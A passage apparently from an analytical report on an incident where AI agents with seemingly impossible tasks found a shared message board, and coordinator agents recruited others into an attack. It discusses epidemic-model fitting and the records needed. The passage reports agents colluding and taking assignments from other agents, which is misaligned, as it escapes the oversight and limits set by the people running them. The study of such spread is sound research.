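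R0 is less informative here because one message may recruit hundreds of agents while thousands of other messages recruit none. The board also had coordinators, one of which sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. A coordinator's assignment differs from a chance contact with an equal. An agent that reads many messages about the same project may also be responding to reinforcement.

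To fit an epidemic model to this incident, researchers would need the following records for every agent launched, including those that never found the board:

- the model, instructions and task, and whether the task was possible
- the start and end of the run
- the time of each visit to the board and the messages read
- the time at which the agent first joined the attack, if it did
- the messages it wrote afterwards, and which agents read them

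Wijk and colleagues provide some of this information. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and charted when agents first read the board, first wrote on it and first joined the attack. They caution that they had to reconstruct the times, that a small part of the communication is missing and that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

The analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it lacks a comparison group, which is the most important gap for an epidemic fit. To estimate how much the board contributed, researchers would have to count how many agents with the same model and equally impossible tasks attempted something similar without ever finding the board.
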